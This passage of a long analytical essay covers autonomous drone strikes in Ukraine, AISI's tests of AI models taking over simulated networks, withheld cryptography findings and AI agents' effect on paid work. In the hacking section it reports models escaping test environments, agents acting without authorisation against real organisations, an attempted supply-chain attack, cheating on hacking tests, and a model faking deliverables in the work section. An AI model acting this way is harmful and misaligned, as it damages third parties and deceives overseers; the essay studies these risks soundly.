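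A treaty banning every weapon below the first row would take away a defence navies have relied on for decades. If it allowed any weapon as long as a person had chosen the general area, it would permit the Molniya. Negotiators could require a person to approve each target, but Toner's operator who always presses "OK" would satisfy that rule.

Beskrestnov's account makes it harder to classify a drone as autonomous, because a long-range drone may fly under radio control for most of its journey and start choosing targets only when the defenders jam it. Whether it acts autonomously on a given flight would then depend partly on whether they jam it. An inspector could not settle the question by examining the drone in a warehouse, and a software update could change the answer.

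So Toner was right that nobody can usefully count autonomous weapons, but we can still classify a single attack by whether a person chose the object that the weapon hit. Someone does in an ordinary FPV strike, but nobody chose the petrol station, if the investigators are right. Courts and investigators routinely establish how someone used a weapon, although they need evidence from the wreckage or the operators.

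Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many now favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross firmly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer. The committee has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can predict well enough. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on where and for how long the weapons operate.

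Judging a weapon by what it targets, where it operates and for how long is more promising than relying on a single definition of autonomy. Aegis fires at missiles, usually over open sea, for as long as its crew leaves it switched on. A drone searching a city for targets differs in all three respects, even though software selects the target in both cases. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines took a similar approach, defining the mines as those set off by a person, without referring to autonomy.

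Politics is now a bigger obstacle to regulation than wording. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, when the convention's experts were due to report to a review conference. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any rule that would cover its drones.

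### Cheap drones or clever ones

Michael Horowitz, who doubted that military AI would stay exclusive, has described a new era of "precise mass". Armies used to have a few expensive, accurate weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. Cheap sensors, commercial electronics and software now let even a fairly poor country field large numbers of accurate weapons.

The war in Ukraine supports much of this, but most of the evidence is about cheap drones, with or without AI. *Engines of war* cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, that short-range drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. Both figures include drones that a pilot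 steers all the way to the target.

By a rough calculation, AI guidance contributed little at first. Suppose Ukraine had used all 10,000 of its AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and 75 per cent of them had hit their targets, compared with 15 per cent of its other 1.99 million drones. The AI drones would have made 7,500 of about 306,000 hits, or 2.5 per cent. Drones had therefore changed the fighting before AI guidance was common. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, still thought the AI revolution on the battlefield had not arrived, although both sides were adding machine learning for narrow tasks such as homing in on a target.

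Since then AI has mainly helped drones keep working as jamming improved. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. The cable adds weight and limits where a drone can go, but its success suggests that drones would have been widespread in the war even without last-mile software.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubts that any of this amounts to a revolution. In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that loss rates in Ukraine were similar to those of the world wars, and that results still depended heavily on how well soldiers dug in, spread out and coordinated their weapons. He thinks each new weapon causes heavy losses until the other side adapts, and that the net change is much smaller than the first results suggest.

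Evidence from the front line partly supports his view. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones seemed to be making the front more static, because neither army could gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. The Western Front was also largely static in 1916.

But large changes can happen behind a static front. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* quotes a Ukrainian soldier as saying in the summer of 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to carry supplies on foot. Armies used to need aircraft or long-range artillery to cut a road like that. At sea, Scharre pointed out, Ukraine largely neutralised Russia's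 Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats. It spent a few tens of millions of dollars to sink and damage warships worth hundreds of millions. Biddle's argument fits the fighting at the front better than these two cases, but neither depended on a weapon choosing its own target.

Scharre expects a larger change, which he thinks is decades away, when combat moves too fast for people to take part in decisions. He calls this point a "battlefield singularity" and compares it to stock markets, where trading programs react within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but two armies have no equivalent. The drones he saw in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not work together, and he considers 10,000 drones hunting separately very different from 10,000 that cooperate.

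The attack on Zaporizhzhia shows why autonomy and cooperation may not arrive together. The drones resisted jamming because they sent and received no signals, but this also meant they could not share what they saw by radio. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes other Russian drones, long-range models with cameras, that use mesh networks, in which each radio can pass messages on to the next. This makes the network harder to break, but it still relies on signals that a defender can try to jam. A large swarm would have to share information and resist jamming at the same time, which is a good reason to take Scharre's long estimate seriously. However, the prediction that autonomous targeting would stay out of reach was very soon proved wrong.

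### Weeks to copy the hardware

Government researchers in Kyiv take apart Russian attack drones, including ones that failed to explode, to find out what has changed. When Laichter visited them in October for *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026), they had recently found a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. A drone can use this sensor to navigate when jammers block satellite signals.

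CSIS found that either side could copy the other's hardware within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, and CSIS thought in 2025 that encryption was helping Ukraine keep a lead. The Russians seem to have been less careful. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so they could study its pictures and code.

Much of the technology was never secret. Ukrainian developers use image-recognition software that anyone can download for free. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Any lead Russia had in autonomous drones was short. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and by the end of July, Fedorov had said that Ukraine was running its own tests in occupied Crimea, with systems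 that select targets independently.

Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia lags in the most advanced AI models and succeeded by investing in narrow military uses. That fits Toner's view that how AI is used matters more than who has the best research. Restricting access to the largest models would have done little to prevent the attack on the petrol station, because the attack needed only image recognition on a cheap computer.

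Although both sides can copy autonomous drone technology, it may hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Ukraine makes its own jamming equipment, but Beskrestnov said it imports the missiles that are effective against Russia's long-range drones. As more of those drones operate without radio and satellite signals, jamming will protect Ukrainian cities less, and Ukraine will depend more on how many missiles its allies are willing to send.

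## Hacking and codebreaking: the strongest recent case for a jump

Toner expected AI to affect cybersecurity early, partly because a hacker needs only a computer and a connection, whereas an army has to build even its cheapest drones and carry them to the front. She told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that progress is much faster in software than in hardware, especially in government. Buying a new autonomous tank is slow and clumsy for the Pentagon, while a hacking unit can automate its work a little at a time.

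Her other reason was that machine learning does well when a system can try something, find out at once whether it worked and try again. A robot learns slowly because each attempt happens in the physical world, but engineers can train a hacking system by letting it attack a simulation of an opponent's network over and over.

Toner had little evidence for this at the time. The Pentagon's research agency had run an automated hacking contest in 2016, and she believed none of the entries used machine learning. She expected learning algorithms to gradually take on a larger role. That is roughly what happened until 2026, when the change became much harder to call gradual.

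### The simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must find a weakness in a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, completed 73 per cent of them.

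A real attack usually takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

After models beat both, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, which complete the table.

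| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
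| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for each success, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI gave the models a goal and no instructions for reaching it. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

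*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many conditions AISI attached to the result. The testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict what public users can do with the models. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. This matters a lot because an alert security team might notice and stop an attack that takes 15 or 40 hours. AISI had also turned off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

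The most awkward caveat is that an error in setting up the network gave the models better starting access than AISI intended, so they could skip part of the attack. Nobody knows whether they would have got in without that access. The error matters less for comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed.

Zero Energy was also small. It had no cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and none of the old equipment and careless users that make real networks easier to attack. AISI thought the models could have done even better with a bigger budget or a human guide.

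AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is whether it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second test fairly closely, except that the target was a simulation.

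### A break in the trend, or a threshold?

A model that stops one step short of taking over a network has failed. As with the fifty-step job, counting only complete successes can make steady progress look sudden, so the partial scores are more informative.

On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, those averages would mean that Opus 4.6 got each step right about 95.3 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview about 97.6 per cent. Halving the error rate in this way would have raised the chance of finishing from about 22 to 46 per cent. The actual completion rates were lower, at 0 and 30 per cent, probably because a few steps were much harder than the rest. Much of the apparent jump in April was therefore a threshold effect, although halving the error rate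 in one generation is still fast.

AISI also tracks time horizons for hacking tasks, but at 80 per cent success instead of 50. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

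By a rough estimate, Mythos Preview arrived about sixteen months ahead of the trend. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was 16 minutes. About seven months later, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, which would have taken 23 months at the February rate. The estimate is crude because it rests on only six long tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line. The true lead could also be larger, because AISI had no tasks longer than twelve hours to test the model's limit.

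Sixteen months is very short compared with the atomic bomb's thousands of years, but a government planning its defences around the old trend would have expected to have until summer 2027.

In May AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Later evidence favours a faster trend. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and a competitor would probably have needed longer if the leap had come from one company's secret method. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw the new skills as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. The Astra models then extended the gains in the autumn.

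The trend itself depends on how much computing the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use during an attack added about the same amount to its score, and the researchers found no point at which this stopped. AISI limits computing tightly when it measures task length so that it can compare models over the years. When its researchers raised such limits for *More compute, more capability*, progress looked faster because newer models make better use of extra computing. A forecaster who relied on tests with tight limits would therefore have been more surprised by what models could do in 2026 than one who relied on tests with looser limits. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate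 what AI agents* reports that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run, which looks like the clearest jump of all. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, reports a less stark difference between the two models on a wider range of problems, some of them on real software and hardware.

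| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The newer model did about twice as well on most of these tests, and more than four times as well on the easy problems. Those are large gains for one generation, but much smaller than the change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Zero Energy happened to be too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and well within its successor's reach. The elite problems were still too hard for both models.

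So progress in hacking did speed up in 2026, and models also crossed thresholds that made the change look even larger. High scores also call for some caution, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking tests.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software before attackers could use a model like Mythos Preview. Sceptics doubted that the model was as dangerous as the company said. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well in many tests and its release caused no catastrophe.

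For several months events seemed to support the sceptics. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

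On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed for testing a company's own defences with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

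Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures do not show how each attacker got in. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

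The attackers that the NCSC observed used no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

An attack can be much more dangerous without being new. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and has forgotten to update one. An intruder with time to examine 50 of them has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, but software that examines all 1,000 will find it every time. Companies have always left some weaknesses unrepaired because an attacker probably wouldn't notice them, which is riskier when software can search every computer at little cost. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point when he said the danger came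 from flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

A week after saying that attackers had gained no new abilities, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because the first was about what criminals were doing with cheap models and the second was about the best models available. The important question is how long it will take before criminals can do with cheap models what the best models can do now.

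AISI has estimated this delay for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. If the shorter delay applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, open models would have caught up with them between August and November, which is about when the attacks increased. The timing may be a coincidence, since better attack software and stolen access could also explain the increase. AISI also cautioned that its estimate might not hold for the sudden gains of that spring. By the same calculation, an open model equivalent to GPT-6.2 Astra could become available between March and June 2027.

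During security tests in the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the test, mostly by basic means. In a separate incident at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. These incidents fit badly with the idea that AI is a better version of ordinary software, because a conventional security-testing program does not choose a new target.

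### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

A model that can find flaws in software can help attackers break in, and it can also help the software's makers fix those flaws. Horne said that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

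Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, thinks the outcome depends heavily on who acts first. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he called the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable". A country that repairs its systems before others can attack them is much safer. A country that moves first can also hide ways of breaking into its rivals' systems and use the threat of attack to deter them. Danzig does not expect a permanent winner. He describes AI as a "continuous revolution" and thinks waiting for artificial general intelligence to settle everything is an excuse for doing too little now.

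His argument is important because it explains how a short lead in AI could produce a longer advantage in espionage or sabotage, even if AI improves steadily and everyone gets it within a year. Hidden access to a rival's power grid, for example, could remain useful long after the rival has an equally good model, at least until someone finds it.

The interviewer Teddy Collins, who helped write the US government's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, described a related mistake. Officials often told him they understood that AI was a big deal, but then gave as an example some process that it might speed up by 30 per cent within 18 months. They imagined only small improvements to what they already did. Danzig agreed that this was a problem and recalled that his law firm had first thought of the personal computer as a good word processor.

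The NCSC thinks attackers have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that all the problems of attack are technical. Many of a defender's problems involve other people. A hospital may know that a computer needs an update but be unable to switch it off while doctors are using it. An attacker's AI can also fail a hundred times with little consequence, while a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a payroll or a power station causes the damage itself. Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on.

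This suggests that better AI could make the best-defended systems safer and the worst-defended ones much less safe. A company that updates its products automatically can turn the discovery of a flaw into protection for millions of customers within days. A small council with old equipment and no security staff benefits little, and the published fix may even show attackers what to look for.

The months before open models catch up are one of the "adaptation buffers" that Toner recommended using. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI sees the delay similarly, as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. Once an open model catches up, its developers cannot monitor who uses it or reliably prevent misuse. A shorter delay therefore gives the hospital less time to schedule its updates.

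### Findings that the laboratories kept back

Toner thought in 2019 that states could keep their hacking tools secret partly because the tools have few other uses. If computer security researchers had believed their work could transform health care and education, she said, they might have been less willing to sit in a windowless basement at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes. That explanation is weaker now because general models can hack, and companies want to sell those models to hospitals and schools.

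A company can still keep a particular discovery to itself. In 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies told the US government but did not publish the details. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

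The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose such findings carefully but thinks nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would repair them.

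An older case supports her. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, invented what became the most famous method of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method in 1977, so GCHQ was alone in knowing it for only about four years. AI could shorten that period, because any company with a comparable model can use it on the same problem, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking lasted only weeks.

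The argument for restricting the findings is stronger than it would be for an ordinary software flaw, which a company can often repair in its own program within days. Replacing a widely used form of encryption can take many years, because banks, phones, satellites and government offices all have to change together. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages in the meantime may be able to read them later. A lead of a few months could therefore be very valuable to an intelligence agency, and early publication could do irreversible harm.

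Outsiders cannot see a proof on a company's server or learn how many other laboratories have found the same proof. The NSA's request makes the most sense if OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of all other laboratories, including those in China. If they are not, a pause would give the other laboratories time to use the weaknesses before anyone began replacing the encryption.

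## AI agents and paid work: fast progress, slower economic change

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have improved at paid work about as fast as at hacking. Failure matters more in most paid work, because a client or an employer has to accept the result, while a program that breaks into networks can fail a hundred times and still be useful. So far, the measured effect of agents on productivity and employment has been much smaller than their gains in ability. Economists disagree about whether larger effects will come later or not at all.

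### From an hour to a working day

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures what AI can do by how long the same tasks take people. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b). H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half, and b controls how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer.

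The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

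In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If growth is smooth, going from one hour to a full eight-hour working day takes three doublings, or about eleven months at this pace. It would have taken 21 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

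The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. If the seven-month doubling had continued, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then. The difference equals about thirteen months of progress at the old rate, and it accumulated over twenty months through many models from several companies.

The individual horizon estimates are much less certain than they sound. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that guess was much too conservative. METR has since moved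 to new, harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but 27 hours in November is quite close to her January guess.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

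Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which took place at time horizons above an hour, where longer tasks are harder.

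The more important doubt is how well these tasks represent work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. The human times come from people who were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the company's code would often need less time. METR says that, for these reasons, an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job with an eight-hour day.

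To estimate the gap, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on converting one kind of score to another, so I would not be surprised if they were off by a lot.

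 An error would have to be enormous to close the gap, though.

### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on messier work. It uses 240 projects, most from freelancers who had already done the work for clients, including floor plans, product designs, animated videos and sound effects for games. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

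| Date | Best result | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 16.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% |

Many of the failures in 2025 were basic. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next, or handed in files that would not open. The successes were mostly in sound, images, reports and charts. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2 per cent, so its few successes were on cheaper projects than average.

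Anthropic published the November results when it released Claude Fable 5.2. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the best model from July, so OpenAI took at most about four months to pass Anthropic's leading July model on this test.

Part of the rise is a threshold effect, because a client either accepts a floor plan or rejects it, and the agents' work had been improving for some time before clients would pay for it. When Mazeika and colleagues had people compare the work in pairs, newer models did steadily better than older ones, even though almost none of the work was good enough to sell.

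The agents also had better tools and more money. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an account of the July results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the result. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. If it had spent the full amount on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the average freelancer charged. At November's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project. American export controls interrupted the July test after 218 of the 240 projects, but Fable 5 would still have come first if it had failed the remaining 22.

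These costs don't include checking the work, which still needs a person. According to 新智元, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges did. In one project GPT-5.5 had faked the pictures of a three-dimensional model, and only someone who opened the model would have noticed. The same results did not support the idea behind time horizons, that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. That idea seems to hold for programming but not across the index, so an architect or an animator cannot use METR's curve to predict when AI will be able to do their work.

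The index leaves out much of ordinary employment. Its designers started from 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and ended with 23. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that depend on talking to a client or working in a team. A freelance project also begins with a written brief and ends on delivery, while an employee has to notice what needs doing and remember instructions from last month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its staff.

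### What has reached the economy

Adoption is rising more slowly than any of these scores. The Census Bureau's figure of about 17 per cent of American firms in March 2026 counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better measure. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that American workers used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. The time workers estimated they saved came to 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If they used that time to produce more, AI had raised output per hour by up to 1.3 per cent since the release of ChatGPT.

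Productivity has been growing faster, too. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated from preliminary data that American output per hour had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He saw this as an early sign of gains from AI. The St. Louis estimate works out at a little under half a percentage point a year, so AI could account for roughly a third of the 1.3-point increase in the growth rate. But one year of faster growth is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies from year to year and statisticians revise the figures for years.

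The evidence on jobs is mixed and depends on which workers are studied. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The comparison accounts for a firm having a bad year, but it is harder to rule out that the fall reflects technology companies having hired too many junior workers during the pandemic.

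Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. By 2024 chatbots had made almost no difference to either, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than about 1 per cent. Their study covers tools that helped people write and search, and was done too early to measure the effect of agents that can finish a day's work.

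A fall in employment is easiest to see in call centres. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

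The Philippines seems to contradict this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the country's call-centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. The industry's association says contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

Some economists explain the growth by citing William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI makes each call cheaper, companies may offer more calls. AI may also help companies move the work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article cites research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5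 per cent. Another explanation in the article is that AI is still too weak to replace the workers.

The two sets of figures can both be right. If an American company closes a call centre in Ohio, gives the simple questions to a chatbot and sends the difficult ones to Manila, employment falls worldwide and rises in the Philippines. Job growth there has probably slowed as well. Doubling in nine years requires growth of about 8 per cent a year, while 60,000 new jobs on a base of nearly 2 million is about 3 per cent, if both figures cover the same firms. AI probably caused part of the global decline, but Revelio's figures show only that the decline coincided with the spread of AI.

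### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known forecast of a small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won a Nobel prize in 2024. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he published that year, uses a result from growth theory that the gain in productivity is about equal to the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

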